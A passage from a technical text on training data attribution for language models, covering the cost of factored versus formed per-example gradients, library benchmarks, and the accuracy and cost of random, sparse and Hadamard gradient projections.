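For a passage of 512 tokens and a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, the layer's gradient has 16.8 million entries. Its exact factors, 512 activation vectors and 512 output gradients, contain 4.2 million numbers. Computing the dot product of two gradients from their factors requires filling two 512-by-512 tables at 4,096 multiply-adds per cell, about 2.1 billion in total. Forming one full gradient requires summing 512 outer products, which takes about 8.6 billion multiply-adds, but each dot product between full gradients then takes only 16.8 million.

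Scoring a single pair with the factors takes one-eighth as many multiply-adds as forming both gradients and comparing them. With many training passages and only a few queries, the computation needed to form the queries' gradients becomes negligible. Scoring one training passage against $Q$ queries then takes $2.15\,Q$ billion multiply-adds with factors and $8.59 + 0.017\,Q$ billion with a formed gradient, so the factors require less computation for up to four queries.

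The balance depends heavily on the length of the passages. For the same layer:

| Tokens per passage | Numbers in the factors | One factored dot product | Forming one gradient | Forming is cheaper from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.26 million | 8.4 million | 0.54 billion | never |
| 128 | 1.0 million | 134 million | 2.1 billion | 19 queries |
| 512 | 4.2 million | 2.1 billion | 8.6 billion | 5 queries |
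| 2,048 | 16.8 million | 34 billion | 34 billion | 2 queries |
| 8,192 | 67 million | 550 billion | 137 billion | 1 query |

Up to 45 tokens, a factored dot product takes less arithmetic than a dot product of two full gradients, even when those gradients have already been computed, so forming them never saves arithmetic. The factors take less storage than the full gradient up to $n_i n_o / (n_i + n_o)$ tokens, which is 2,048 here. At 512 tokens, they take a quarter of the space. For a model made of such layers, storing the factors would cut a 16 GB gradient to 4 GB without any loss, but that is still far too much to store for each of a million examples.

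Operation counts leave out the time a GPU spends moving data. Gray and colleagues studied gradient norms during training, where the backward pass already does the multiplications for the weight gradient. They compute each example's gradient separately before summing over the batch, which adds little arithmetic. By their formulas, this takes less arithmetic than factored norms for the 4,096-by-4,096 layer when examples are longer than about 45 tokens. But the program must write out a full-size matrix for every example, and by their count of memory traffic, this method moves less data than factored norms only above about 2,900 tokens.

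### How dattri-LLM chooses

dattri-LLM makes the choice separately for each layer and each operation. To compare $B_1$ examples with $B_2$ others, it weighs

$$B_1 B_2\, T^2 (n_i + n_o) \quad \text{against} \quad (B_1 + B_2)\, T\, n_i n_o + B_1 B_2\, n_i n_o$$

and takes the smaller. The choice doesn't change the scores, apart from rounding. If the program projects the factors to 64 numbers each before multiplying them, the same formulas apply with 64 in place of $n_i$ and $n_o$. The factors are then smaller only for passages of fewer than 32 tokens, so a projected gradient usually takes less space as a 64-by-64 matrix.

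Liu and colleagues tested the rule on Pythia-410M, using full gradients, one query and passages of 32 to 2,048 tokens. It was never more than about 2.8 per cent slower than the better of the two fixed choices. Up to 512 tokens, always forming the gradients took 16 to 50 per cent longer than following the rule. At 2,048 tokens, always using the factors took about 17 per cent longer. These timings are consistent with the model's layer widths of 1,024 to 4,096, for which the two methods need equal computation at somewhere between 580 and 920 tokens. At 32 tokens, always forming the gradients also used 4.8 times as much memory. The rule ignores memory traffic, but it worked well on this model and GPU.

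dattri-LLM averaged 3.2 times the throughput of the fastest competing library in a test that scored 512 passages of 512 tokens on four H200 GPUs, with models of 0.5 to 110 billion parameters. For gradient dot products on the 3-billion-parameter model, it processed 186 passages per second, compared with 64 for Kronfluence, 43 for Bergson and 35 for LogIX. On the 110-billion-parameter model, dattri-LLM processed 6.9 passages per second and Bergson 4.9, while Kronfluence and LogIX ran out of memory.

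These figures say little about the choice of route. dattri-LLM projected the factors in these runs, which makes both routes cheap, and Kronfluence has no projection. A smaller test with full gradients is more informative. It used Pythia-410M, 1,024 passages of 512 tokens, one A40 GPU and the same batch size for every library. The times are in seconds:

| | dattri-LLM | Bergson | Kronfluence |
|---|---|---|---|
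| Dot product, 1 query | 45 | 53 | 50 |
| Dot product, 16 queries | 58 | 121 | 57 |
| EK-FAC, 1 query | 223 | 278 | 347 |
| EK-FAC, 16 queries | 230 | 461 | 360 |

LogIX ran out of memory in all four cases. For dot products, most of the time goes into the forward and backward passes, which every library has to run, so a better gradient routine can't save much. EK-FAC involves more work on the gradients themselves, and dattri-LLM's lead is larger there.

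The gap can be much wider on shorter passages. With 512 passages of 128 tokens, 64 queries and the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, full-gradient EK-FAC took 447 seconds in dattri-LLM and 4,560 in Bergson. The scores were about equally accurate: their rank correlations with leave-one-out retraining were 0.434 and 0.432. Using factors is more efficient when passages are short, but other differences between the two programs may also contribute to the gap.

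Capturing gradients need not take much memory either. When computing dot products on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model one passage at a time, dattri-LLM used 18.8 GB with projected factors, while Kronfluence used 43.5 GB. The model's weights alone take about 15 GB.

### Embeddings and normalization layers

An embedding layer looks up one row of a table for each token. This is equivalent to multiplying the table by a vector that has a 1 at the token's position in the vocabulary and zeros elsewhere. The activation dot product of two positions is therefore 1 if they hold the same token and 0 if not, and the double sum shrinks to

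$$\sum_{t,s\,:\;x_t = x'_s} \delta_t^\top \delta'_s ,$$

where $x_t$ is the token at position $t$ and $\delta_t$ is the gradient at the embedding's output. The savings are large. Li, Tramèr and colleagues calculate that the embedding gradients of just ten examples would take about 1.5 GB for GPT-2. The formula also means that this layer contributes nothing to the score of two passages with no tokens in common.

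Normalization layers rescale activations and then multiply each coordinate by a learned weight. The gradient of those weights is $\sum_t \hat{x}_t \odot \delta_t$, where $\hat{x}_t$ is the normalized activation and $\odot$ multiplies coordinate by coordinate. It isn't a sum of outer products, so the double sum doesn't apply. It has 4,096 entries in a model of that width, far fewer than its factors have, so the program can compute it directly.

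### Shared weights

Many language models, including GPT-2, use one matrix both to look up the input tokens and to score the next tokens. The gradient for that matrix is the sum of an input part and an output part. The dot product of two examples' gradients has four terms, including two cross-terms that pair one example's input part with the other's output part. A program that treats the two uses as separate layers and adds up their dot products omits the cross-terms.

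El Mais, Chehab and colleagues (2026), in *Is Weight Tying Still Beneficial for Decoder-Only LLMs in Private Settings*, describe the same problem for gradient norms and write that they know of no way to compute the cross-term without forming the gradients. However, the double sum already provides one, since both parts are sums of outer products of the same shape. Let $h'_s$ be the final hidden vector at position $s$ of the second passage, and $\pi'_s$ the gradient with respect to the scores of all possible next tokens there. The cross-term is

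$$\sum_{t}\sum_{s} \pi'_{s}[x_t]\;(\delta_t^\top h'_s) ,$$

where $\pi'_s[x_t]$ is the entry of $\pi'_s$ for token $x_t$. Ding, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Delving into Differentially Private Transformer*, had already published a similar lookup for norms, but their algorithm starts from an output-side gradient with one row for every item in the vocabulary. Liu and colleagues avoided the issue in their speed tests by leaving out the embeddings and the output layer. That is simpler, but the resulting score ignores part of the model.

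### Packed sequences and batch normalization

Training pipelines often pack several short documents into one sequence to avoid wasting space. If the attention mask stops tokens from attending to other documents, each document's gradient is the sum of the outer products at its own positions. Without such a mask, the loss on a later document also depends on activations at an earlier document's positions, so the earlier document's sum includes part of the later one's gradient. The sums still add up to the correct gradient for the whole sequence, but part of it is assigned to the wrong document. Adding a mask only for attribution separates the documents' gradients exactly, but they are then gradients of a slightly different loss from the one used in training.

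Batch normalization, common in image models, rescales each example during training with the mean and variance of the whole batch. Every example's loss therefore depends on the others, and no example has a gradient of its own. The usual remedy is to switch the layer to evaluation mode, where it uses fixed averages from training, so each example's loss is independent of the rest of the batch. Transformers mostly use normalization layers that work on one token at a time and don't have this problem.

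### Models split across devices

In data-parallel training, every GPU holds a full copy of the model, processes its own examples and averages its gradients with those of the other GPUs. A program that needs per-example gradients has to capture them before the averaging. If a model is too large for one GPU, its parameters are split across devices, for instance with PyTorch's fully sharded data parallelism (FSDP). In FSDP the hooks on individual parameters don't run, so dattri-LLM uses a signal at the end of the backward pass to tell when a step is complete. Each GPU writes its own records, and the library merges the indexes when it reads the records back.

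LogIX supports only full copies of the model. In tests by Liu and colleagues, it handled models of up to 32 billion parameters on 141 GB GPUs but ran out of memory at 72 billion, where the weights alone take about 145 GB.

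## Random projection and the Johnson-Lindenstrauss guarantee

The simplest way to shrink a per-example gradient $g_i$ is to multiply it by a random matrix $P$ with $k$ rows and $p$ columns. The product $Pg_i$ has only $k$ entries, each a random weighted sum of all $p$ entries of the gradient. These sums are too few to recover the original entries, but they approximately preserve dot products between gradients, provided that the query gradient is multiplied by the same matrix. The Johnson-Lindenstrauss lemma shows how large $k$ has to be.

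### The lemma

William Johnson and Joram Lindenstrauss published the result in 1984. One version with explicit constants starts from any $n \ge 2$ points in $\mathbb{R}^p$, any error $\varepsilon$ between 0 and 1, and any whole number

$$k \ge \frac{8 \ln n}{\varepsilon^2 - \varepsilon^3} .$$

There is then a $k \times p$ matrix $P$ such that every pair of points $x, y$ satisfies

$$(1-\varepsilon)\,\lVert x-y\rVert^2 \;\le\; \lVert Px-Py\rVert^2 \;\le\; (1+\varepsilon)\,\lVert x-y\rVert^2 .$$

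The condition doesn't depend on the number of parameters $p$. For a million points and an error of 10 per cent, about 12,300 coordinates are enough, whether the model has 100 million parameters or 8 billion.

The proof uses a random matrix whose entries are $+1/\sqrt{k}$ or $-1/\sqrt{k}$ with equal probability. *Sparse Matrix-based Random Projection for Classification* (2013) shows that, for any one vector, the squared length grows by more than a factor of $1+\varepsilon$ with probability at most $e^{-(\varepsilon^2-\varepsilon^3)k/4}$. The same bound applies to the probability that it falls below $1-\varepsilon$ times its original value. The $n$ points have $n(n-1)/2$ pairwise differences, and each can grow or shrink too much. With $k$ as above, each of these failures has probability at most $1/n^2$, so the probabilities add up to less than 1 and at least one matrix works for all pairs.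 Adding $4\ln(1/\delta)/(\varepsilon^2-\varepsilon^3)$ rows brings the probability of drawing a matrix that fails for some pair below $\delta$.

No other map can reduce the dimension much further. *The Sharp Dimension Bound in the Johnson–Lindenstrauss Lemma* (Jain, 2026) proves that, up to a constant factor, the smallest sufficient $k$ is the smallest of $p$, $n-1$ and $\ln(2+\varepsilon^2 n)/\varepsilon^2$. The proof's main construction came from the AI model GPT-5.6 Sol. For a million points and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the logarithm is 9.2, compared with 13.8 for $\ln n$. A gradient index can't easily use this reduction, because Jain's map is fitted to a known set of points and the index must also handle future queries. A random matrix doesn't depend on the data, so it works just as well for those queries, as long as nobody chooses them based on the matrix.

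### From distances to dot products

Attribution needs dot products, which follow from lengths by the identity

$$\langle x, y\rangle = \tfrac14\left(\lVert x+y\rVert^2 - \lVert x-y\rVert^2\right) .$$

Suppose $x$ and $y$ have length 1 and $P$ preserves the squared lengths of $x+y$ and $x-y$ to within a factor of $1 \pm \varepsilon$. Then

$$\left|\langle Px,Py\rangle - \langle x,y\rangle\right| \le \tfrac{\varepsilon}{4}\left(\lVert x+y\rVert^2+\lVert x-y\rVert^2\right) = \varepsilon .$$

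For vectors of other lengths, the bound is $\varepsilon\lVert x\rVert\lVert y\rVert$, which scales with the lengths of the two gradients rather than with their dot product. An error of 0.05 in cosine similarity is therefore minor when the true value is 0.5, but can change the sign when the true value is 0.02.

### Bias and variance

The bound covers the worst case. For the typical error, let the entries of $P$ be independent normal numbers with mean 0 and variance $1/k$. The estimate $\langle Px,Py\rangle$ is then the average of $k$ independent terms $uv$, where $u = r^\top x$ and $v = r^\top y$ for a vector $r$ of standard normal numbers. Since $\mathbb{E}[rr^\top]$ is the identity matrix,

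$$\mathbb{E}[uv] = x^\top\, \mathbb{E}[rr^\top]\, y = \langle x,y\rangle ,$$

so the estimate is unbiased. To find its variance, write $c = \langle x,y\rangle$ and split $v$ into a multiple of $u$ and a remainder $w$ that is independent of $u$:

$$v = \frac{c}{\lVert x\rVert^2}\,u + w, \qquad \operatorname{Var}(w) = \lVert y\rVert^2 - \frac{c^2}{\lVert x\rVert^2} .$$

For a normal variable $\mathbb{E}[u^4] = 3\lVert x\rVert^4$, and the cross-term averages to zero, so

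$$\mathbb{E}[u^2v^2] = 3c^2 + \lVert x\rVert^2\lVert y\rVert^2 - c^2 = \lVert x\rVert^2\lVert y\rVert^2 + 2c^2 .$$

Subtracting the squared mean $c^2$ and dividing by $k$ gives

$$\operatorname{Var}\langle Px,Py\rangle = \frac{\lVert x\rVert^2\lVert y\rVert^2 + \langle x,y\rangle^2}{k} .$$

Setting $x = y$ gives $2\lVert x\rVert^4/k$, which matches the variance that *Binary Random Projections with Controllable Sparsity Patterns* (2020) states for a projected squared length. For two unrelated gradients of length 1, the standard deviation of the projected inner product is $1/\sqrt{k}$, or 0.016 at $k = 4{,}096$, so halving the error takes four times as many coordinates.

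Random signs do at least as well as normal entries. *Bridging Dense and Sparse Maximum Inner Product Search* (2023) derives the variance of the inner-product estimate for random signs, which adds only $-2\sum_i x_i^2y_i^2$ to the numerator of the formula for normal entries. More generally, the extra term is $(s-3)\sum_i x_i^2 y_i^2$, where $s$ is the fourth moment of an entry scaled to variance 1. *Hashing Algorithms for Large-Scale Learning* (2011) notes that a normal entry has $s = 3$ and a random sign has $s = 1$, the lowest possible value. If both gradients have all their weight on the same coordinate, random signs give no error, while normal entries give a variance of $2/k$. If the weight is spread over millions of coordinates, the extra term is negligible. The formal guarantee is also the same for random signs, and *On Sparsity and Sub-Gaussianity in the Johnson-Lindenstrauss Lemma*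 (2024) extends it to all entries of variance 1 whose tails are no heavier than a normal variable's.

*Transferability for General Reasoning* (2026) uses projected gradients to choose training data for reasoning models and reports that random signs worked better than normal entries at $k = 4{,}096$. It attributes this to light tails and low variance. But normal entries also have light tails, and the variances differ noticeably only when a few coordinates dominate both gradients. Either that happened here or the difference came from ordinary variation between training runs.

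### The largest error in a search

Someone who searches an index looks at the highest scores, and those are where large positive errors collect. Suppose that the query gradient and $N$ training gradients all have length 1 and are orthogonal to one another, so that every true score is zero. With normal entries in $P$, the $N$ estimated scores for this query are independent normal numbers with a standard deviation of about $1/\sqrt{k}$. The chance that one of them exceeds $z$ standard deviations is roughly $e^{-z^2/2}$. Setting $N e^{-z^2/2} = 1$ gives the approximate size of the largest:

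$$\max_i\, \langle Pg_q, Pg_i\rangle \approx \sqrt{\frac{2\ln N}{k}} .$$

For a million examples, this is 0.082 at $k = 4{,}096$ and 0.021 at $k = 65{,}536$. These values are slightly high because the formula uses 5.26 standard deviations for the largest of a million draws from a normal distribution, and the average is 4.86. Using 4.86 gives 0.076 and 0.019. The tail bounds above are looser, guaranteeing only that no error exceeds 0.134 at $k = 4{,}096$ with a probability of at least one half.

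A training example related to the query has to stand out from these chance scores. The table gives the expected number of unrelated examples that outscore a related one, assuming the related one's score is exactly right.

| True cosine | k = 4,096, 1 million examples | k = 4,096, 365 million | k = 65,536, 1 million | k = 65,536, 365 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 260,000 | 95 million | 5,200 | 1.9 million |
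| 0.02 | 100,000 | 37 million | fewer than 1 | 56 |
| 0.05 | 690 | 250,000 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.08 | fewer than 1 | 56 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At $k = 4{,}096$, an example with a true cosine of 0.05 is effectively impossible to pick out from a million others, even though its score is more than three standard deviations above zero. Using 16 times as many coordinates makes it possible to detect similarities a quarter as large.

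For a fixed $k$, the results get worse as the data set grows, because each new unrelated example is another chance for a large error. The number of false matches above any given score is proportional to $N$. To keep the largest chance score constant, $k$ only has to grow in proportion to $\ln N$, so going from one million to 365 million examples takes 43 per cent more coordinates per example. However, storage limits usually favour a smaller $k$, since a larger data set leaves less disk space for each example.

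Real gradients depart from this model in two ways. Many of them are similar, so their errors are partly shared and the largest error is somewhat smaller. They also differ in length, which makes the errors worse for raw dot products. A gradient ten times as long gets chance scores ten times as large, so examples with long gradients take up many of the top ranks even when they are unrelated to the query.

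Cosine similarity removes the effect of gradient length. *Sign-Full Random Projections* (2018) recommends estimating it by dividing by the lengths of the projected vectors rather than the true lengths. For a true cosine $\rho$ and large $k$, this lowers the variance of the estimate from $(1+\rho^2)/k$ to $(1-\rho^2)^2/k$. The variance is 50 times smaller at $\rho = 0.9$ but barely changes near $\rho = 0$, so the number of false matches stays about the same.

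Projection error affects sums of scores less than it affects rankings. Because $P$ is linear, the projected scores of a group add up to the projected score of its summed gradient, and the error depends on the length of that summed gradient. For 100,000 orthogonal gradients of length 1, that length is only about 316. The linear datamodeling score relies on such sums, which is another reason it is a weak test of the top of a ranking.

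### What the lemma leaves out

The lemma does not bound the relative error of an estimated cosine. At $k = 4{,}096$, the estimate for a true cosine of 0.01 has the wrong sign about a quarter of the time. Reducing the standard deviation to a tenth of that cosine would take a million coordinates. *Optimal compression of approximate inner products and dimension reduction* (2016) describes bounding relative error as a harder problem than bounding additive error. It also proves that, unless $\varepsilon$ is very small, even additive error $\varepsilon$ requires on the order of $\ln(2+\varepsilon^2 n)/\varepsilon^2$ dimensions for any method.

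*A Unified Theory of Random Projection for Influence Functions* points out that the lemma also doesn't cover the influence score, because preserving distances between gradients doesn't control the effect of inverting a projected curvature matrix.

### The projection in TracIn

In their appendix, Pruthi and colleagues propose storing projections for this Gaussian estimator, with each training gradient first multiplied by the step size. They note that a larger $k$ lowers the variance, but they give no formula for the variance and no rule for choosing $k$.

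They compared projections of several sizes on a digit classifier with 240,000 parameters, measuring how well the projected scores correlated with the first-order TracIn scores. Their largest demonstration used the final layer of an image classifier trained on 1.28 million ImageNet pictures. They projected that layer's gradients to 1,472 numbers at each of three checkpoints, using the more efficient method for a single layer. Even a dense projection of that size would produce chance cosines of up to about 0.14. They did not measure accuracy in this demonstration, but the most helpful pictures mostly belonged to the same class as the test picture. With 1,000 classes, that would rarely happen by chance, so the true similarities were probably well above the noise.

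### Measured effects of the projection dimension

Schioppa (2024), in *Efficient Sketches for Training Data Attribution and Studying the Loss Landscape*, measured how many coordinates a projection needs to preserve plain gradient dot products. The paper compared projected and exact dot products for 4,096 pairs of examples, using GPT-2 fine-tuned on Wikipedia text. All the projections were more efficient substitutes for a dense matrix. With the best of them, the correlation passed 0.95 at 1,024 coordinates, 0.98 at 4,096 and 0.99 at 8,192, each the smallest power of two that sufficed.

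The variance formula explains these numbers well. If the gradients have equal lengths and the true cosines have a standard deviation of $\sigma$, the expected correlation is about

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + 1/(k\sigma^2)}} .$$

With $\sigma = 0.1$, this gives a correlation of 0.954 at 1,024 coordinates, 0.988 at 4,096 and 0.994 at 8,192, and it predicts that half as many coordinates would miss the target in each case. So a correlation of 0.99 is easy to reach when true similarities typically differ by 0.1, but it is a much weaker guide to whether the best match among a million examples will rank first. Chang and colleagues, who also rescale the gradients, still saw retrieval improve up to 65,536 coordinates on their 8-billion-parameter model.

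A test on video generation fits the formula less well. Wu, Paschalidou and colleagues (2026), in *Motion Attribution for Video Generation*, compared cosines of projected gradients with cosines of full ones:

| Coordinates | Rank correlation with full gradients |
|---|---|
| 128 | 0.469 |
| 512 | 0.747 |
| 1,024 | 0.757 |
| 2,048 | 0.761 |

The rise in correlation from 128 to 512 coordinates is about what the formula predicts. But if random error were the only problem, the correlation should have reached about 0.90 at 2,048 coordinates instead of levelling off at 0.76. One possible cause is Fastfood, the matrix Wu and colleagues used, which is structured so that it takes little compute to apply. Schioppa proved that it badly distorts the lengths of some vectors. However, Fastfood performed well in Schioppa's own GPT-2 test, so the cause remains unclear.

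Wu and colleagues chose 512 coordinates for data sets of 10,000 clips, where cosines can reach about 0.19 by chance. They used the scores to select the best tenth of the clips for fine-tuning, which tolerates much larger errors than identifying the single most influential clip. The scores would be a poor basis for that second task.

Projection preserves cosines almost perfectly when $k$ is very large. In *Select or Project?*, Hinterleitner, Schoenegger and Roth (2026) projected the gradients of a 1.2-billion-parameter language model to 1 per cent of their size, or about 12 million coordinates. The cosines between projected gradients had an agreement of about 0.999 with those between full gradients, as expected when the error has a standard deviation of 0.0003.

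Despite that accuracy, the gradients were poor at finding the right example. For each of 988 training examples, Hinterleitner and colleagues took a paraphrased prompt, let the model write a new answer, and tried to pick out the original from five candidates. The full gradient succeeded 21.8 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for guessing. Gradients from a few weight matrices, chosen one at a time for the best success rate, reached about 36 per cent with no projection. Some of that gain may be overfitting, because they reported the same success rate they had used to choose the matrices. Still, a projection that closely preserves the full gradient also preserves its flaws.

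### The cost of a dense matrix

For an 8-billion-parameter model, a projection matrix with 4,000 rows has 32 trillion entries. At four bytes each, they take 128 TB, which is 8,000 times the size of the index the matrix would produce for a million examples. A matrix of random signs needs only one bit per entry but still takes 4 TB.

Applying the matrix is also slow. It takes $kp$ multiply-adds per example, while computing the gradient takes roughly $3pT$ for a passage of $T$ tokens. For a 512-token passage, the projection takes about 2.6 times as much arithmetic as the gradient if the matrix has 4,000 rows, and about 43 times as much if it has 65,536.

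Programs can avoid storing the projection matrix by regenerating it when needed. A random number generator started from the same seed always produces the same sequence, so the program can create one block of the matrix, multiply it by the matching part of the gradient, and discard it before creating the next block. The index then has to record only the seed, not the matrix. In dattri-LLM, Liu and colleagues derive a seed for each layer and keep it fixed across training steps and GPUs. The seed has to stay fixed because if two gradients are projected with independent random matrices, the dot product of the results averages zero, whatever the dot product of the original gradients.

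Regenerating the projection matrix saves memory but doesn't reduce the arithmetic. Schioppa first tried keeping dense matrices in memory on a V100 GPU. Only 128 rows fitted for a single layer of GPT-2, and 32 for the token embeddings, so reaching 4,096 rows took many passes. The GPU code released with TRAK regenerates the matrix instead. It took 0.36 seconds per gradient at 4,096 rows, 4.0 seconds at 65,536 and 15.5 seconds at 262,144. Such code is hard to make fast. Schioppa's own version in Triton, a higher-level GPU language, took 12.9 seconds at 32,768 rows, compared with 2.0 seconds for TRAK's.

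Projecting each layer separately takes less computation. If $L$ layers of equal size each get $k/L$ rows, the total falls from $kp$ multiply-adds to $kp/L$. The variance stays about the same if every layer has an equal share of the gradient's squared length. In the worst case, one layer has all of it, so only that layer's $k/L$ rows are useful and the variance is $L$ times as large.

Hinterleitner and colleagues used TRAK's code to project the gradients of each of 113 weight matrices separately, with the number of rows in each projection proportional to the number of parameters in the matrix. Projecting the gradients to 1 per cent of their size still took about 158 hours on H100 GPUs, because they projected the candidates anew for every query, making nearly 6,000 projections at about 96 seconds each. Storing each projected gradient for reuse would have cut the time to an estimated 53 hours.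 Computing the exact dot products of the full gradients took only about 4 hours, so for a few thousand comparisons a dense projection takes far more time than it saves.

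## Hadamard, sparse and masking projections

A dense random matrix multiplies every entry of a gradient by $k$ different numbers, and most of that arithmetic is unnecessary. The fast Johnson-Lindenstrauss transform mixes the entries by addition and subtraction, then keeps $k$ of the results. A sparse transform adds each entry to only a few of the $k$ outputs, often just one. A random mask copies $k$ entries and discards the rest.

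### A small example

Take the gradient $g = (4, 2, 2, 1)$, which has squared length 25, and reduce it to $k = 2$ numbers.

The fast transform first multiplies each entry by a random sign. For example, the signs $(+,-,+,+)$ turn $(4, 2, 2, 1)$ into $(4, -2, 2, 1)$. The Hadamard transform then replaces pairs of entries with their sum and difference, in $\log_2 p$ rounds. Pairing neighbours gives $(2, 6, 3, 1)$, and then pairing entries two places apart gives $(5, 7, -1, 5)$. Dividing by $\sqrt{p} = 2$ gives $(2.5, 3.5, -0.5, 2.5)$ and restores the squared length to 25. The program then picks $k$ of these entries at random and multiplies them by $\sqrt{p/k}$. With $k = 2$, picking the second and fourth gives $(4.95, 3.54)$, whose squared length is 37. The six possible pairs have squared lengths of 13, 25 or 37, which average 25.

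A sparse transform with one nonzero number per column multiplies each entry by a random sign and adds it to a randomly chosen output. Suppose the signs are the same as before, the first and third entries go to output 1, and the others go to output 2. The result is $(4+2, -2+1) = (6, -1)$, whose squared length is also 37.

A mask that keeps the first and third entries and multiplies them by $\sqrt{2}$ gives $(5.66, 2.83)$, which has a squared length of 40. Keeping the second and fourth entries instead would give a squared length of 10.

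All three methods are right on average, but their costs differ enormously. For a model with 8 billion parameters and $k = 4{,}096$:

| | Operations | Number of operations |
|---|---|---|
| Dense matrix | $kp$ | 33 trillion |
| Fast transform | $p \log_2 p$ | 0.28 trillion |
| Sparse transform, $s$ nonzeros per column | $sp$ | 8 billion for $s = 1$ |
| Mask | $k$ | 4,096 |

The fast transform has to hold the whole gradient in memory, about 34 GB at four bytes per number, unless the program treats each layer separately. The sparse transform stores only $k$ running totals, because a hash function can compute each entry's output position and sign, and it can skip entries that are zero. With a mask, the program can avoid computing the discarded entries.

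### Concentrated gradients and collisions

Suppose the gradient is instead $(5, 0, 0, 0)$. After sign mixing, every entry is 2.5 or $-2.5$, so any two give a squared length of exactly 25. The sparse transform moves the 5 to one output, which also gives no error. The mask gives 50 if it keeps the first entry and 0 if it doesn't. A mask that keeps 4,096 of 8 billion entries would almost always lose a single large entry.

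The random signs are essential because the Hadamard transform can concentrate an evenly spread vector into a few entries. For example, it turns $(1,1,1,1)$ into $(2,0,0,0)$, which is hard to subsample. Random signs make this very unlikely. For a vector of length 1, Schioppa bounds the probability that any mixed entry exceeds $t/\sqrt{p}$ by $2p\,e^{-t^2/2}$. With 8 billion parameters, there is at least a 99 per cent chance that no entry exceeds 7.5 times the typical size.

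Sparse transforms can distort the length of a vector with two large entries. If both entries of $(1, 1, 0, \dots, 0)/\sqrt{2}$ land in the same output, they add or cancel, and the squared length becomes 2 or 0 instead of 1. With one nonzero per column ($s = 1$), this happens with probability $1/k$. Every such matrix fails for some pair of entries, because with fewer rows than columns, two columns must have their nonzero in the same row. Dasgupta, Kumar and Sarlós, in *A Sparse Johnson-Lindenstrauss Transform* (2010), use an argument of this kind to show that a guarantee for all vectors needs at least $1/(16\varepsilon)$ nonzeros in some column. If each entry is split across $s$ outputs, two entries that share one output cause an error of only $1/s$.

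The mean squared error of a sparse projection is no larger than that of a dense matrix. For $s = 1$, the projected dot product equals $\langle x, y\rangle$ plus a term $\pm x_i y_j$ for every pair $i \ne j$ that shares an output, which happens with probability $1/k$. Squaring and averaging these terms gives exactly the same variance as for a dense matrix of random signs, but the errors are distributed differently. For the two-entry vector, a dense matrix is usually off by about $1/\sqrt{k}$, while the sparse one fails completely with probability $1/k$ and is otherwise exact. An index projects all its gradients with the same draw, so a collision between two important parameters affects every example in which both matter.

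These rare failures make the worst-case guarantee much weaker. According to *An Introduction to Johnson-Lindenstrauss Transforms* (Freksen, 2021), one nonzero per column works for every vector once $k \ge 2/(\varepsilon^2\delta)$, where $\varepsilon$ is the allowed error and $\delta$ is the allowed probability of failure. For a 10 per cent error and $\delta = 0.01$, this projection needs 20,000 rows, while dense signs need about 2,400. Covering all pairs among a million points requires a $\delta$ of about one in a trillion, which raises the requirement to 200 trillion rows with one nonzero per column and 12,600 with dense signs.

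Using more nonzeros per column fixes this. Freksen describes constructions that need on the order of $\ln(1/\delta)/\varepsilon$ per column, with as few rows as a dense matrix. *Sparsity Lower Bounds for Dimensionality Reducing Maps* (Nelson and Nguyễn, 2012) proves that some sets of $n$ vectors need at least on the order of $\ln n / (\varepsilon \ln(1/\varepsilon))$ nonzeros per column. For a million vectors and a 10 per cent error, this is 60 times an unknown constant. But the vectors behind these lower bounds have only a few nonzero entries. A gradient spread over many thousands of parameters has so many small collisions that they largely average out.

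Spread matters much more for masks. If a mask keeps each coordinate independently with probability $k/p$, the variance of a dot product is

$$\Big(\frac{p}{k} - 1\Big)\sum_i x_i^2 y_i^2 .$$

For two gradients of length 1 spread evenly over all $p$ coordinates, this is about $1/k$, as with a dense matrix. If both gradients lie in the same 1 per cent of the coordinates, it is 100 times larger.

Restricting attribution to one layer, a popular choice, is also a kind of mask. On fine-tuned GPT-2, Schioppa compared dot products from single-layer gradients with those from the full gradient. The correlations ranged from 0.38 to 0.90 for six transformer layers and was 0.16 for the token embeddings. A sketch of the whole gradient reached 0.98 with 8,192 numbers, far fewer than the gradient of any of those layers contains.

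### RapidIn's shuffle and sum

RapidIn, the attribution system in *Token-wise Influential Training Data Retrieval for Large Language Models* (Lin, Long and colleagues, 2024), uses a close relative of the sparse transform. It shuffles the gradient's entries, gives each a random sign, splits them into $k$ equal groups and sums each group. The transform's matrix therefore has one nonzero per column, and every output sums the same number of entries.

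A full shuffle would require a list of billions of positions. According to Towards AI's write-up of the same title, RapidIn avoids this list by arranging the gradient as a matrix and repeatedly permuting its rows and columns. Repetition helps only if the matrix changes shape between rounds, because repeated row and column permutations of a matrix with a fixed shape are equivalent to a single round.

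huawei-lin's code repository, *RapidIn*, defaults to 20 shuffles and 65,536 outputs. Its example needs 8 GB of disk space for 57,000 training examples, enough to store 65,536 two-byte numbers for each. Lin and colleagues report compression by a factor of more than 200,000, which is about right for the full gradient of a 7-billion-parameter model at four bytes per parameter. The repository's example, however, uses small adapter matrices, whose gradients are much smaller before compression. Lin and colleagues also report that queries, which read the stored vectors, are sped up by a factor of more than 6,326.

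### Schioppa's sketches for GPUs and TPUs

In 2024, Schioppa adapted the fast transform to modern accelerators. The starting points were FJL, the original fast transform, which ends with a sparse random matrix instead of a plain subsample, and FFD, which uses the Fastfood matrix. Fastfood expands $k$ numbers into $p$, so a program has to apply its transpose to shrink a gradient. The transpose cuts the gradient into blocks $x_b$ of $k$ entries and computes

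$$\text{FFD}(x) = \sigma \sum_{b=1}^{p/k} B_b\, H\, \Pi_b\, G_b\, H x_b ,$$

where $\sigma$ is a fixed scale, $H$ is the Hadamard transform, $G_b$ multiplies each entry by its own standard normal number, $\Pi_b$ shuffles the entries and $B_b$ applies random signs.

The signs are applied last, so they can't alter inputs that the first Hadamard transform handles badly. For example, a gradient might equal $1/\sqrt{k}$ throughout the first block and zero elsewhere. The first $H$ turns that block into $(1, 0, \dots, 0)$, and $G_b$ multiplies the 1 by a single normal number $\gamma$. The remaining steps preserve length, so the squared length is $\sigma^2\gamma^2$ however large $k$ is. With $\sigma = 1$, it falls within 10 per cent of the correct value only about 5 per cent of the time. Schioppa suggests that FFD works on real gradients because they don't resemble such inputs.

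The replacements apply the signs first or use a different random matrix:

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{AFFD}(x) &= \sqrt{p/k}\; R_k\, H''\, G\, H' B x \\
\text{AFJL}(x) &= \sqrt{p/k}\; R_k\, G\, H' B x \\
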